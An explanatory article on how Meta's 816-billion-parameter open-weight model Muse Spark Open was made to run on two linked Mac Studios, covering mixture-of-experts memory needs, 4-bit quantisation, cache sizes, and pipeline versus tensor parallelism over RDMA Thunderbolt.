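# How Meta and Apple got Muse Spark Open running on two Mac Studios

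## The October 2026 release and the ideas needed to follow it

Muse Spark Open is an AI model that Meta released on 15 October 2026 for anyone to download. It has 816 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. Models of that size normally run on servers in data centres, but Meta and Apple had worked together for several months so that this one could also run on two linked Mac Studios, Apple's compact desktop computers for professional users. Each Mac needs 512GB of memory, and Apple had not yet begun to sell Mac Studios with that much memory on the day of the release.

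Meta announced the model in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) and described it as the first in its class to run on a desktop in this way. The same day, Apple released a new version of MLX, its open-source software for running AI models on its own chips, and a research post, *Local and Distributed Large LLM Inference with MLX and RDMA* (2026). The post contains Apple's speed tests of Muse Spark Open on groups of two and four Mac Studios.

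The two chief executives then congratulated each other on the social network X, an unusual exchange given that the companies' leaders had criticised one another over privacy for years. Rijo (2026), in *Apple and Meta team up to run Meta's 816B Muse model*, transcribed the posts. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta wrote that the model "runs great on new Mac Studios thanks to work with @johnternus and Apple". John Ternus, who had taken over from Tim Cook at Apple on 1 September, replied "Congrats to the team!" and praised how efficiently a model of that scale ran "right from your desk". Quintet (2026), in *Apple and Meta Join Forces to Run Massive AI Model on the Mac*, interpreted the posts as a public celebration of a partnership. Apple issued no press release, so its only public statements were Ternus's reply and the research post.

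Meta first released Muse Spark Open in August as Muse Spark 1.2. The October version has extra safety training, according to PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), a post by the Meta team that works on the PyTorch machine-learning framework. Meta added this training because people who download a model run it without the filters that a company can place around its own service. The model and the newer Muse Spark 1.3 share a base, which is the network before the later rounds of training that shape its behaviour.

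Meta released Muse Spark Open but kept a stronger model, Muse Wonder, to itself, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta opens a weaker AI model while keeping the frontier closed*. Two days after the release, Lambert (2026) wrote in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* that Muse Spark Open was the strongest American model that people can download "by quite some margin". Lambert still placed it behind the best Chinese models, but judged the gap to be about half what it had been.

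### Parameters, tokens and open weights

Running a language model is mostly multiplication. The computer turns the input text into numbers, multiplies them by the model's parameters (also called weights) through many successive layers, and turns the result back into text. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed and are stored in very large files. Anyone with those files, suitable software and a big enough computer can run the model.

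Text enters and leaves the model as tokens, which may be short words, pieces of longer words or punctuation marks. Engineers measure a model's speed in tokens per second and its context in tokens. Context is the text the model can take into account at once, which includes the user's question, any accompanying documents and the answer so far. Muse Spark Open has a maximum context of 1 million tokens. Meta built it for coding and for agentic work, in which a model carries out a long task in many steps. Such work quickly fills the context with source files and the results of earlier steps. Apple's tests used contexts of 8,192 and 65,536 tokens, the longer of which is about a fifteenth of the maximum.

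An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download and run. People often call such models open source, but a developer can publish the weights without the training data and can attach conditions to their use. Meta chose its own Muse Model License, whose "limited commercial terms" let many developers use the model for free. Fried (2026), in *"Mommy and daddy" play nice*, summarised the licence as one that allows commercial use. That is correct, but the free terms don't cover every developer, so a company that wants to build a product on the model has reason to read them first.

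### Mixture of experts

The model's internal design is what makes a desktop version practical. A dense model uses every parameter in the calculation for every token. Alongside Muse Spark Open, Apple tested two dense models, Mistral Medium 3.5 with 128 billion parameters and Qwen 3.8 with 27 billion.

Muse Spark Open is a mixture of experts instead. A large part of such a model consists of separate sub-networks, the experts, and for each token a small routing component picks a few of them to do the work while the others sit idle. Meta gives the number of active parameters, those that the model uses for a given token, as 42 billion. That is about 5% of the total. (Some coverage rounds the figure to 40 billion, as Voorhees (2026) did in *Meta Releases Muse Spark Open, an Over 800 Billion Parameter Model*.)

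Using only some of the experts for each token reduces the computation required, but not the memory. The next token may need different experts, and the computer cannot tell in advance which ones, so it has to keep all 816 billion parameters in memory it can read quickly. Muse Spark Open has more than six times as many parameters as Mistral Medium 3.5 but uses only a third as many for each token. Those proportions suit a machine with a lot of memory but less computing power than a rack of data-centre chips, such as a top-end Mac Studio.

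### Unified memory and MLX

Most of the multiplication in an AI model happens on a graphics chip, or GPU. In a typical desktop PC with a separate graphics card, the GPU and the main processor each have their own memory, and the GPU's is much smaller than a very large model needs. Weights that do not fit on the card have to move back and forth between the two memories, which is slow.

Macs with Apple's own chips have unified memory, a single pool that the processor and the GPU share. The GPU in the M5 Ultra, the chip in these Mac Studios, can therefore use up to 512GB. The chip's memory bandwidth, the rate at which it can move data out of that memory, is 1.2 terabytes per second. Muse Spark Open still needs two machines, even after quantisation, which means storing each weight with fewer bits to save space.

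The software that uses this hardware is MLX, which Apple describes as an array framework (a library for calculating with large grids of numbers) and tunes for its own chips. Developers use MLX to load a model's weights, run the model, or train it further on new examples. MLX can also divide a model among several Macs, which then exchange intermediate results over Thunderbolt 5 cables. They do this through remote direct memory access (RDMA), which lets one computer read or write another's memory with very little delay.

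### Prefill and decode

A model answers a request in two stages, and different parts of the hardware limit each one.

Suppose a programmer gives the model 8,192 tokens of code and asks it to find a bug. The model first processes the prompt, a stage called prefill, while the programmer waits for anything to appear on the screen. Because the whole prompt is available from the start, the GPU can work on many tokens in parallel, and the more multiplications it can do per second, the sooner it finishes. Apple calls the time to the first token "essentially compute bound".

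In the next stage, decode, the model writes its answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. For every token, the chip has to fetch the active parameters from memory again, and when it serves a single user, it does relatively little arithmetic with each of them. The GPU spends much of its time waiting for data, so memory bandwidth limits the speed. The mixture of experts helps because the chip fetches 42 billion parameters per token instead of 816 billion.

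The M5 Ultra improves on its predecessor, the M3 Ultra, in both respects. Its GPU has circuits dedicated to multiplying grids of numbers, which Apple calls Neural Accelerators, and they shorten prefill. Its memory bandwidth is 1.2 terabytes per second, up from 819 gigabytes per second, which speeds up decode. A single figure for tokens per second measures only decode, so it is little help in estimating how long a user with a large codebase will wait for an answer to begin.

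### What each company contributed

Meta supplied the model and tried the finished setup on practical jobs, using its coding tool, Muse Code. With everything running on the Macs, the model fixed bugs and added features in Ice Cubes, an open-source iPhone app for the social network Mastodon. It also used the video editor DaVinci Resolve to go through footage frame by frame, pick out the strongest moments and crop them.

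Apple supplied the M5 Ultra, MLX, the technology for linking the machines, and the benchmarks, so the Mac's speed figures come from the company that sells it. But Apple named its benchmarking tool and published a sample command, so owners of the same hardware can repeat the measurements.

Most of what is public about the working relationship comes from one telephone interview that Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, gave to Fried. Wang said the companies had worked together for several months. He gave much of the credit for bringing them together to Daniel Gross, a former Apple executive who now works at Meta.

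Beyond that, the companies have disclosed very little. They have not explained which engineers wrote what, or whether Meta changed the model to suit the Mac. Meta has not stated how many bits per weight it used in its own demonstration, although Apple ran its tests with a 4-bit format. Nobody has published a contract. Neither company has announced a payment, and Rijo found no financial terms and no report that any exist. That is not enough to support the statement in Rijo's summary that "there is no money involved".

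So how much should a reader take from Meta's statement that it optimised the model for the M5 Ultra? It would be easy to imagine two companies designing a chip and a model for each other. The dates point to something more modest, since most of the parts existed before October:

- RDMA over Thunderbolt 5 arrived with version 26.2 of macOS, the Mac's operating system, and Apple devoted a session of its 2026 developer conference to running models across several Macs with MLX.
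- In August Apple (2026) was already promoting linked Mac Studios as a way to load the largest open-weight models. It advertised a group of four as up to three times faster than one.
- Meta released Muse Spark 1.2 that same month.

Meta and Apple probably adapted an existing model to existing machines. That would have meant adding support for the model's architecture to MLX, converting the weights to a smaller format, and tuning the result to run well. Meta directs Mac users to one product of such work, an adapter for Muse Spark Open in MLX LM, Apple's package for running language models. "Co-optimised" is a fair description of this work, but it would be too strong if it implied that either company had designed its product around the other's. The "several months" of work could have begun before August, so it could have influenced the model itself, but neither company has pointed to any such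 influence.

### Where else the model runs

Meta did not make the model for the Mac alone. It lists many other ways to use it, and most of them involve servers.

| Way of using the model | Options that Meta lists |
|---|---|
| Paying a host to run it | Baseten, Fireworks AI, Groq, Modal, Nebius, OpenRouter, Together AI |
| Downloading the weights | Amazon SageMaker AI, Google Cloud Model Garden, Hugging Face, Microsoft Foundry Models |
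| Software for running it | SGLang, vLLM, TensorRT-LLM, Hugging Face Transformers, Apple MLX, llama.cpp, Unsloth |
| Chips with specific optimisations | AMD, Apple, Intel, Nvidia |

Meta has published more engineering detail for server chips than for the Mac. PyTorch describes a set of kernels that Meta's engineers wrote in a language called Helion. Kernels are the small programs that carry out individual operations on a GPU. On Nvidia's GB300, the Helion kernels ran between 1.03 and 3.95 times as fast as custom kernels written in hardware-specific languages. The same code also worked on AMD's MI350, where it raised the whole model's throughput by 3%. The gap between these results is a reason to be careful with speed claims, because a large speedup in one operation can make little difference to the speed of the whole model.

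Meta also added support for the model to TorchTitan, a PyTorch tool for large-scale training, so that developers can train it further for their own purposes. Other groups have begun to repackage the weights. Unsloth's *Muse-Spark-Open-816B-A42B-GGUF* is a version for llama.cpp, which runs on macOS and Linux and gives Mac owners a way to run the model without MLX.

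## How an 816-billion-parameter model fits in two computers' memory

Two Mac Studios with 512GB of memory each have 1,024GB between them. Muse Spark Open's weights alone need about 1,630GB in their original 16-bit format, so the model does not fit. Quantisation reduces the weights to about 493GB, which would nearly fill one machine but takes up roughly half the combined memory of two.

### Why the idle experts take up memory too

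The way the model selects its experts makes it impractical to load only the 42 billion parameters used for a given token, though doing so would save a great deal of memory.

*Muse Spark Open* (Fernandez, 2026) reports that the model has 62 layers and uses eight of the 256 experts in each layer that has experts. NVIDIA (2026) gives the same expert counts, as does *What Muse Spark Open's 816B size means for developers* (Owen, 2026), which is based on a launch post by Hugging Face, which hosts the weights.

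Each token reaches a layer as a long list of numbers. The layer's router multiplies that list by its own small set of weights to score each of the layer's 256 experts. The eight experts with the highest scores process the token. The layer combines their outputs and passes the result to the next layer, where another router selects from another 256 experts. Each router's scores depend on the output of the layer before it, so the software can't look up in advance which experts a token will need.

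For each token, the model uses 8 of its 256 experts, or about 3%, but 42 billion of its 816 billion parameters, or about 5%. The difference comes from the parts of the model that process every token, such as attention, the mechanism that relates a token to the ones before it. The published totals imply that about 25 billion of the active parameters belong to experts and about 17 billion to these shared parts.

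The selection also changes so often that a short text uses most of the model. If a router picked its eight experts at random for each token, 100 tokens would use about 96% of the experts in its layer. Real routers pick some experts more often than others, but a prompt of several thousand tokens will still use a large share of them.

A computer could keep the experts on its internal drive and load them when a token needs them, but this would be slow. Even in a 4-bit format, each token's experts take up about 14GB, so a drive that reads 10GB per second would need 1.4 seconds to load them. Some of the experts would already be in memory from earlier tokens, but the process would still be far slower than reading everything from memory.

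A programmer also cannot keep only the coding experts and delete the rest because, as Owen explains, the experts do not specialize in subjects such as Python or medicine. Each one learns whatever patterns training happened to send to it, and nobody labels them.

### From 16 bits to about 4.5

Meta provides the weights in two formats. The first is BF16, which uses 16 bits, or two bytes, for each weight:

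816 billion × 2 bytes = 1,632 billion bytes, or about 1.63TB

This agrees with the "more than 1.6TB" in Apple's research post. Owen gives about 1.5TB for the same files, probably because some software counts a terabyte as 2<sup>40</sup> bytes, about 10% more than a trillion. In those units, the files come to 1.48TB. BF16 would need four 512GB Macs instead of two.

The second format is NVFP4, a 4-bit format designed for NVIDIA's Blackwell chips. Four bits allow only 16 codes, which in NVFP4 stand for 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4, 6 and their negatives. A model's weights are mostly small fractions, which these values can't represent well on their own. The format therefore divides the weights into small blocks and stores a scale for each block, and the computer multiplies every value in the block by that scale. *Muse Glimmer 30B NVFP4*, by Preyazz, describes the layout for a smaller Meta model: 16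 weights to a block, an 8-bit scale for each block, and one further scale for each tensor (a whole grid of weights).

Suppose the largest weight in a block is 0.12. With a scale of 0.02, the computer can store it as 6, because 6 × 0.02 is 0.12. A weight of 0.034 in the same block would ideally be stored as 1.7, but the nearest available value is 1.5, so the computer later reads the weight back as 0.03. The error is larger for a weight of 0.094, which would ideally be stored as 4.7. The format has no value between 4 and 6, so the computer stores the weight as 4 and reads it back as 0.08.

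Small blocks limit the error from this rounding. An unusually large weight raises the scale for its whole block, but this makes the rounding coarser for only the 15 other weights in that block.

The scales take up some space too. Sixteen 4-bit values need 64 bits, and the shared scale adds 8, which makes 72 bits for 16 weights, or 4.5 bits each. (The scale for the whole tensor covers so many weights that it adds almost nothing.) For the full model:

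816 billion × 4.5 bits ÷ 8 = 459 billion bytes, or about 459GB

### The missing 34GB

Apple puts the NVFP4 model at about 493GB, which is 34GB more than this calculation predicts. It gives no reason for the difference.

The most likely explanation is that some of the weights are still in 16 bits. Developers often quantise only part of a model, as they did with Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that Meta released in August. Classmethod's *I tried running Meta's open-weight Muse Glimmer 30B on DGX Spark* describes an NVFP4 version that takes up 25.42GB, whereas converting every weight to 4 bits would bring it to roughly 15GB. Its developers quantised 364 grids of weights in the part that handles text, but not the image encoder, the output layer or the embeddings, which are the lists of numbers that the model first substitutes for each token.

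Something similar would explain the size of Muse Spark Open. Each weight kept in 16 bits takes 11.5 bits more than it would in NVFP4, so an extra 34GB corresponds to about 24 billion weights, or 3% of the model. According to Owen, Hugging Face estimates that the experts hold about 97% of the parameters, which leaves about 24 billion for everything else. Quantising only the experts would therefore produce a model almost exactly the size Apple reports.

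The match is suspiciously close, though, and there are two reasons not to rely on it. First, the published number of active parameters implies about 17 billion parameters outside the experts, which would explain only 24GB of the gap. The encoder for images, video and sound can't explain much of the rest, because NVIDIA gives its size as 1.8 billion parameters. Second, someone could also have arrived at 493GB by mistaking 459GB for a figure in binary gigabytes, which are larger, and converting it to ordinary ones. Partial quantisation is still the more natural explanation, but it is an inference.

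### The cache of past tokens

The weights take up a fixed amount of memory. The model also needs memory that grows as it works, mostly for a cache of past tokens, usually called the KV cache.

The cache stores numbers used in attention, the step in which each layer compares the token being processed with the earlier tokens in the context. Attention uses two sets of numbers for each earlier token: keys, which determine how relevant that token is, and values, which carry the information to pass on. These numbers do not change once the model has calculated them, so it keeps them in memory instead of recalculating them for the entire context every time it writes another token. As a result, the cache grows with each token.

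Owen reports Hugging Face's calculation that the keys and values take about 250KB per token in BF16, or about 266GB for the full context. Fernandez gives the maximum context as exactly 1,048,576 tokens, so the more precise figure is 254KB per token. Spread over 62 layers, that is 4,096 bytes per layer, enough for 1,024 BF16 numbers for the keys and 1,024 for the values.

The table shows how this adds up on two 512GB machines. The last column is the memory left for macOS, other programs and the intermediate results of the model's calculations.

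| Context in tokens | Cache | Weights and cache | Left out of 1,024GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 2GB | 495GB | 529GB |
| 65,536 | 17GB | 510GB | 514GB |
| 262,144 | 67GB | 560GB | 464GB |
| 1,048,576 | 266GB | 759GB | 265GB |

Images, video and sound take up space in the context along with the user's text. Sound takes 12.5 tokens per second, so an hour of audio adds 45,000 tokens and about 11GB of cache. Muse Spark Open also writes out its reasoning before it answers, and these reasoning tokens take up room in the cache while the model is using them. Users can choose how much effort the model puts into reasoning but can't turn it off.

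### One machine, two or four

A single 512GB Mac has 19GB left once it has loaded the weights. A context of 65,536 tokens, the longer of the two that Apple tested, would take up 17GB of that. The remaining 2GB would have to hold the operating system, the user's coding tool and all the intermediate results.

Apple's measurements of smaller models suggest how large the shortfall is. Qwen 3.8 has about 54GB of weights in the format Apple tested, but used up to 68GB with a context of 65,536 tokens. Mistral Medium 3.5 has about 128GB of weights and used up to 158GB. The cache and intermediate results therefore took about 14GB for Qwen and 30GB for Mistral, not counting anything else on the computer.

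The spare room may be slightly larger than the labels suggest, because computer memory comes in binary gigabytes and a 512GB Mac can hold about 550 billion bytes. If Apple's 493GB figure is in decimal gigabytes, 57GB would be left over instead of 19GB. A context of about 220,000 tokens would fill that space, and that is only a fifth of the advertised maximum. Apple concludes that the model "cannot fit on a single machine" once it is in use. Storing the weights at 3.5 bits each could change that by reducing the model to about 357GB, but the coarser rounding would put its quality at greater risk.

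If two Macs each take half of the layers, each holds 31 layers, with about 247GB of weights. Each also needs to cache only its own layers, which takes 133GB at the maximum context. The total is about 380GB of each Mac's 512GB, so the full million tokens should fit. Meta recommends at least 700GB of graphics memory for running the NVFP4 model on a server (Aleinikov, 2026, *Muse Spark Open vs GLM 5.3 vs Kimi K3*), and the two Macs together have over 300GB more than that.

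A context that long may be impractical even if it fits in memory. Fernandez warns that the advertised maximum may not perform well on every system, and Apple's tests used much shorter contexts. Prefill takes longer as the prompt grows, so on a desktop computer the wait could become a problem with prompts far shorter than memory allows.

Agentic work can also use up the spare memory because a coding tool may start several copies of a task at once, each with its own context and cache. Two contexts of the maximum length would need 532GB, slightly more than the 531GB that the weights leave free. Eight contexts of 131,072 tokens would fit, since they would need the same 266GB as one full context. Storing the cache in 8 bits instead of 16 would halve the memory needed for the cache in each case, but would add a second source of rounding error.

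Four Mac Studios with 256GB each also have 1,024GB in total. An even split would give each one about 123GB of weights and, at the maximum context, 67GB of cache, or 190GB in all. The model's 62 layers don't divide evenly by four, so if each machine takes whole layers, two will hold 16 and two will hold 15. This layout has slightly less usable memory than two large machines, because macOS and intermediate results take up space on four computers instead of two. It also has twice as many graphics chips, though how much they help depends on how the machines share the work.

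### What 4-bit weights cost in quality

The size of the quantised model is much better documented than its quality. Owen reports that Hugging Face describes the NVFP4 version's loss of accuracy as negligible, but this is a judgement, and it doesn't specify which tasks Hugging Face had in mind. According to NVIDIA, Meta made the NVFP4 version itself, so the 4-bit files are an official release.

Hugging Face's *Muse Glimmer 30B NVFP4* compares a 4-bit (NVFP4) version of the much smaller Muse Glimmer with the 16-bit original, using their perplexity on passages from Wikipedia. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next token in a real text. A perplexity of 5 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens. The original scored 5.46 and the 4-bit version 5.69, an increase of 4.25%.

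That is a small but real loss, and it is a poor guide to what will happen on two Mac Studios. Several differences suggest that Muse Spark Open should lose less:

- The Glimmer version also rounds activations, the intermediate numbers that pass between layers, to 4 bits. Preyazz's version of the same model rounds only the weights, which is gentler.
- Its developers quantised the attention weights in all 52 layers. If Muse Spark Open keeps those parts in 16 bits, as its size suggests, the weights that affect every token lose nothing.
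- Larger models usually tolerate quantisation better than small ones.

But perplexity on Wikipedia measures predictions one token at a time, and people will mostly use Muse Spark Open for long programming tasks. Over thousands of tokens, a slightly different choice early on can lead to a different plan, which may be no worse, or to a command with a mistake in it. Finding out whether these differences matter would require running both versions on the same coding tasks many times and comparing how often each succeeds.

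Meta's benchmark scores do not show whether the 4-bit model performs as well as the 16-bit one. Aleinikov reports scores of 76.4 on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 60 on DeepSWE, two tests of coding ability, but Meta did not specify in its announcement which of the two models achieved them. If the 16-bit model did, the scores belong to a version that two Macs cannot run. Apple's tests of the 4-bit model measured waiting time, writing speed and power consumption, but not the quality of its answers. Meta's demonstration with the Ice Cubes app is more encouraging because the model made working changes to a real program while running on the Macs, but a handful of successful jobs is too small a sample to detect a drop of a few percentage points.

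Someone who worries about the loss could try an 8-bit format. The weights would need at least 816GB, which would fit on two 512GB machines and leave up to 208GB for the cache and everything else. That is plenty of memory for most programming work, but too little for a million tokens. Meta has released only 16-bit and 4-bit versions, so the owner would have to convert the 16-bit files. The model would also generate text more slowly, because the computers would have to read nearly twice as much data for the experts used for each token.

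## How the two Macs share the work

Apple tested two ways of dividing Muse Spark Open between two Macs. Pipeline parallelism gives each Mac half of the layers, and the Macs take turns. Tensor parallelism gives each Mac part of every layer, so both work on the same token at once. That can be faster, but the Macs must exchange results more than a hundred times per token, and an ordinary network connection is too slow for this. In December 2025, Apple added support for a faster connection, RDMA over Thunderbolt 5, to macOS.

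### Pipeline parallelism

Mac A holds layers 1 to 31 and Mac B holds layers 32 to 62. While the model is writing an answer, Mac A turns the latest token into a list of numbers, runs the list through its 31 layers and sends the result to Mac B. Mac B runs the remaining layers, chooses the next token and sends it back to Mac A, which repeats the process with the new token.

Mac B waits while Mac A works, because layer 32 needs the output of layer 31. Mac A then waits for Mac B to produce the token, because it needs that token to start computing the next one.

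At 4.5 bits each, the 42 billion active parameters take up about 24GB, which an M5 Ultra needs about 20 milliseconds to read from memory. In a pipeline, Mac A reads its half in about 10 milliseconds, and then Mac B reads the other half in about 10 more. The total is the same as for a single Mac with enough memory for the whole model. Likhomanenko (2026) accordingly told developers in *Explore distributed inference and training with MLX*, a session at Apple's developer conference, that pipeline parallelism does not speed up inference (running a trained model).

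With this scheme, the Macs exchange data only twice per token, so a slow connection does little harm. Apple says it needs "only minimal code changes". MLX's developers relied on the scheme before macOS 26.2, as one of them explained in the online discussion *macOS 26.2 enables fast AI clusters with RDMA over Thunderbolt*.

The Macs have to wait for each other when they handle one request at a time. With two requests, Mac A can begin one while Mac B finishes the other. *Towards Building Private LLMs* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes the general method of breaking a batch of work into smaller pieces and feeding them through one after another. A coding tool that runs several tasks at once could therefore keep both Macs fairly busy, although no single answer would arrive any sooner.

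### Tensor parallelism

A large multiplication consists of many small ones that don't depend on each other, so two computers can divide it between them. Take a tiny layer whose input is the numbers 2 and 3. Its first grid of weights produces two new numbers:

2 × 1 + 3 × 2 = 8

2 × 4 + 3 × 1 = 11

Mac A can calculate the 8 while Mac B calculates the 11, and each needs only its own half of the weights. The layer's next grid combines the two:

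8 × 0.5 + 11 × 2 = 26

Mac A already has the 8, so it calculates 8 × 0.5 = 4. Mac B calculates 11 × 2 = 22. The layer's result is the sum of these two numbers, so the Macs send them to each other and add them. Both Macs then have 26 and can go on to the next layer.

The Macs need only one exchange for two multiplications because they don't combine their results in between. MLX's *Tensor parallelism* explains that this is deliberate. The software's building block for the first grid leaves each part of the output on the machine that calculated it, for a matching block to use.

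Splitting a language model's layer between the Macs normally requires them to exchange results twice, once for attention and once for the experts or their equivalent. Muse Spark Open has 62 layers, so each token needs about 124 exchanges, compared with two in the pipeline. In return, both Macs read their memory at the same time. Each reads about 12GB per token in about 10 milliseconds, which halves the reading time.

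In practice, the saving can come close to that. The developer anupsv (2026) added tensor parallelism to a program for running Llama models, which roughly halved the time per token on two Macs compared with the pipeline. Those Macs were connected over Thunderbolt 5, and Llama is a different model from Muse Spark Open.

Another way to divide a mixture of experts is expert parallelism, which puts whole experts on different machines. Apple did not report testing it. Chen and colleagues used it in 2024 to run DBRX, a model with 132 billion parameters and 16 experts per layer, on Mac Studios with the older M2 Ultra chip. They chose it because it needs less communication than tensor parallelism, but it can divide the work unevenly. If six of the eight experts that Muse Spark Open uses for a token are on Mac A, Mac B finishes early and waits. Splitting every expert in half gives both Macs the same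 amount of work, whichever experts the router picks.

### What RDMA over Thunderbolt bypasses

Macs could exchange data over a Thunderbolt cable long before macOS 26.2, but they treated the cable as an ordinary network. The sending Mac's operating system divided the data into packets and passed them to the hardware, and the receiving Mac's operating system reassembled them. This used processor time and added a delay on both Macs.

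RDMA skips most of that work. A program sets aside an area of memory in advance. The Thunderbolt controller, the chip that operates the port, copies data directly between that area and a similar one on the other Mac. The feature requires Thunderbolt 5 but not a Mac Studio. Apple's *TN3205*, a technical note for developers, uses a group of Mac minis as its example.

In Apple's version of RDMA, the receiving program first has to tell its controller where to put the incoming data, and the sending hardware waits until it has. RDMA on other systems often lets one computer write into another's memory without any action by the program there. Apple's version also requires the two programs to specify messages of the same length, measured in 4KB blocks, or the transfer fails.

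### Why delay matters more than bandwidth

Likhomanenko divides the time for an exchange into latency and transfer time. Latency is a fixed delay for every message, however short. Transfer time depends on the size of the message and the bandwidth of the cable.

The messages sent during decode are short. In the DBRX cluster, each layer's data came to about 24,576 bytes, which the 10-gigabit Ethernet could move in about 20 microseconds (millionths of a second). Yet the Macs spent several milliseconds per layer waiting for one another. Some of that time was spent waiting for a slower machine to finish, but very little of it can have been spent on the transfer itself. Chen and colleagues concluded that latency mattered more than bandwidth.

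Thunderbolt 5 moves such a message in about 3 microseconds. Published figures for its latency vary a good deal:

- Jeff Geerling (2025), in *1.5 TB of VRAM on Mac Studio*, reported that RDMA reduced it from 300 microseconds to under 50.
- *mlx-jaccl-cluster*, a toolkit for linking Macs, lists 25.5 microseconds and a peak bandwidth of 8.05GB per second between Macs with the M4 Pro chip.
- leman, in *macOS 26.2 adds Infiniband over Thunderbolt support*, passed on reports of 5 to 9 microseconds from people who had tried a test version of macOS.
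- Hellas' *Bonus Round I* gives about 7 microseconds for the same generation of Thunderbolt controller under Linux.

These tests probably did not all measure the same thing, and "under 50" is an upper limit. Even so, the fixed delay is longer than the transfer in every case. A cable with twice the bandwidth would save 1 or 2 microseconds per message.

The table combines these delays with the reading times above. It assumes two exchanges per token for the pipeline and 124 for tensor parallelism.

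| Delay per exchange | Pipeline, two Macs | Tensor, two Macs |
|---|---|---|
| 300 microseconds | 20 milliseconds per token | 47 milliseconds per token |
| 50 microseconds | 20 | 16 |
| 25 microseconds | 20 | 13 |
| 7 microseconds | 20 | 11 |

With the old delay, the exchanges would take 37 milliseconds, far more than the 10 milliseconds the Macs save by reading in parallel. With a delay of 50 microseconds, they take about 6 milliseconds, so tensor parallelism is faster. This is why MLX's guide to distributed computing calls the RDMA connection "necessary for things like tensor parallelism".

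The table is useful for comparing the schemes, but it predicts speed poorly. It counts only the time to read the weights and exchange results, and it assumes all the weights are 4-bit. If the parts outside the experts are still in 16 bits, the reading times roughly double. The same calculation for four Macs, at 50 microseconds per exchange, gives 11 milliseconds per token, but KMUG's *맥 스튜디오 4대로 8,160억 매개변수 AI 모델 구동…초당 36토큰 넘어* (2026) reports 36.73 tokens per second, or about 27 milliseconds per token.

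Bandwidth matters more in prefill, when the Macs exchange numbers for many tokens at once. If each token in an 8,192-token prompt needed 24,576 bytes, one exchange for the whole prompt would be about 200MB and take 25 milliseconds, making a 50-microsecond delay negligible.

### MLX's software and the launch steps

RDMA only moves data between two machines. For operations that involve a whole group of machines, MLX uses JACCL, an open-source communication library that Apple also wrote. One such operation is the addition at the end of each half-layer, in which every Mac contributes its partial result and receives the total. JACCL stands for Jack and Angelos' Collective Communication Library. The name is a pun on Nvidia's NCCL and a tribute to Jack Beasley, who led the work on RDMA over Thunderbolt at Apple.

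Likhomanenko demonstrated the setup on four M3 Ultra Mac Studios. With two Macs it goes like this:

1. Connect the Macs with a Thunderbolt 5 cable.
2. Search for "RDMA" in the settings of each Mac, turn on RDMA over Thunderbolt and restart.
3. Install MLX and MLX LM on both.
4. On any computer that can log in to both, such as a MacBook, run `mlx.distributed_config`. This checks how the cables connect the machines and writes a file that lists them.
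5. Run `mlx.launch` with that file, followed by nearly the same command that would run the model on a single Mac.

The MacBook starts the program on each Mac Studio over Wi-Fi or Ethernet. The two Mac Studios then exchange their results over Thunderbolt. MLX LM splits the model using tensor parallelism unless the user adds the `--pipeline` option, which some models don't support.

The second step was harder in the early months, when owners had to go to each Mac in person, start it in recovery mode and type a command. The change suggests that Apple now expects more people to use the feature, although users still have to be comfortable with a command line.

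One setting speeds up the handover between the GPU and the main processor inside each Mac. The GPU does the model's arithmetic and the main processor handles communication, so each exchange between the Macs includes a handover. With 124 exchanges per token, delays from slow handovers would add up, just as delays from a slow cable would. MLX's guide calls the faster setting "pretty critical" for this kind of work.

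### Geerling's tests on M3 Ultra clusters

Most of the early evidence comes from December 2025, when Apple lent Geerling four M3 Ultra Mac Studios, two with 512GB of memory and two with 256GB. Geerling ran large models with Exo, which builds on MLX and could use RDMA, and with llama.cpp, which could not use RDMA and placed different layers on different Macs.

The contrast was clearest with Qwen3 235B, a mixture-of-experts model that fits on one machine. AppleInsider's *AI calculations on Mac cluster gets a big boost* reports that the programs were about equally fast on one Mac, with llama.cpp at 20.4 tokens per second and Exo at 19.5. On two, llama.cpp slowed to 17.2 while Exo rose to 26.2. Exo reached 32 on all four, according to Geerling. It also ran Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter model too big for any one of the Macs, at around 30 tokens per second.

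The second Mac made Exo 34% faster, and four Macs made it 64% faster than one, far short of doubling and quadrupling its speed. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of RDMA, because the two programs differed in how they divided the model as well as in how they sent data.

Creative Strategies' *Running a 1T parameter model on a $40K Mac Studio Cluster* comes closer to isolating the effect of the connection. It reports that Kimi K2 ran at 5 tokens per second over ordinary Thunderbolt networking and 25 with RDMA. It also reports that RDMA cuts latency by 99%, which is hard to reconcile with Geerling's measurements because a 99% cut from 300 microseconds would leave 3 microseconds.

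Later results on the M3 Ultra were better. In Likhomanenko's June 2026 demonstration, four Macs ran Qwen 3.6, a dense model with 27 billion parameters, at nearly three times the speed of one. Six months of software work may account for part of the improvement. The type of model probably matters too, because with a dense model each Mac reads more data between exchanges, so the delays take up a smaller share of the time.

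In its October tests on the M5 Ultra, Apple ran Muse Spark Open on two Macs under both schemes with the same software, a comparison Geerling's tests lacked. Any difference in speed therefore comes from how the Macs divide the work. Apple also tested tensor parallelism on four Macs, and KMUG reports that they wrote much faster than two and produced the first token much sooner.

The new chip also makes latency more important than it was for Geerling. The M5 Ultra reads its memory about 1.5 times as fast as the M3 Ultra, but the cables are still Thunderbolt 5. If each Mac finishes its share of a layer sooner and the exchange takes as long as before, the exchange takes up more of the total time.

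### Do two Macs "behave like one supercomputer"?

Meta wrote that the two Mac Studios "behave like one supercomputer with a terabyte of unified memory". Others had already used similar language. MacRumors' *New Mac Studio Can Be Clustered Together for Faster AI Performance* (2026) reported in August that linked Macs create "a shared memory pool", and Geerling had written of "one giant pool of RAM".

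Each Mac has its own 512GB of memory, its own copy of macOS and its own copy of the program. Mac A's GPU can't read a weight in Mac B's memory. Each Mac's Thunderbolt controller can access only the areas of memory that a program on that Mac has set aside, and according to Apple's technical note, one Mac can't write remotely to the other's memory. All data passes between the Macs as messages that one copy of the program sends and the other has prepared to receive.

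The two Macs work quickly together because each uses the weights in its own memory and sends only the much smaller results over the cable. An M5 Ultra reads its own memory at 1.2TB per second, about 150 times Thunderbolt's maximum of 8GB per second. If Mac A had to fetch Mac B's share of the active weights over the cable, each token would take about a second and a half. Faster software would not turn the two memories into one, because the cable would still be too slow.

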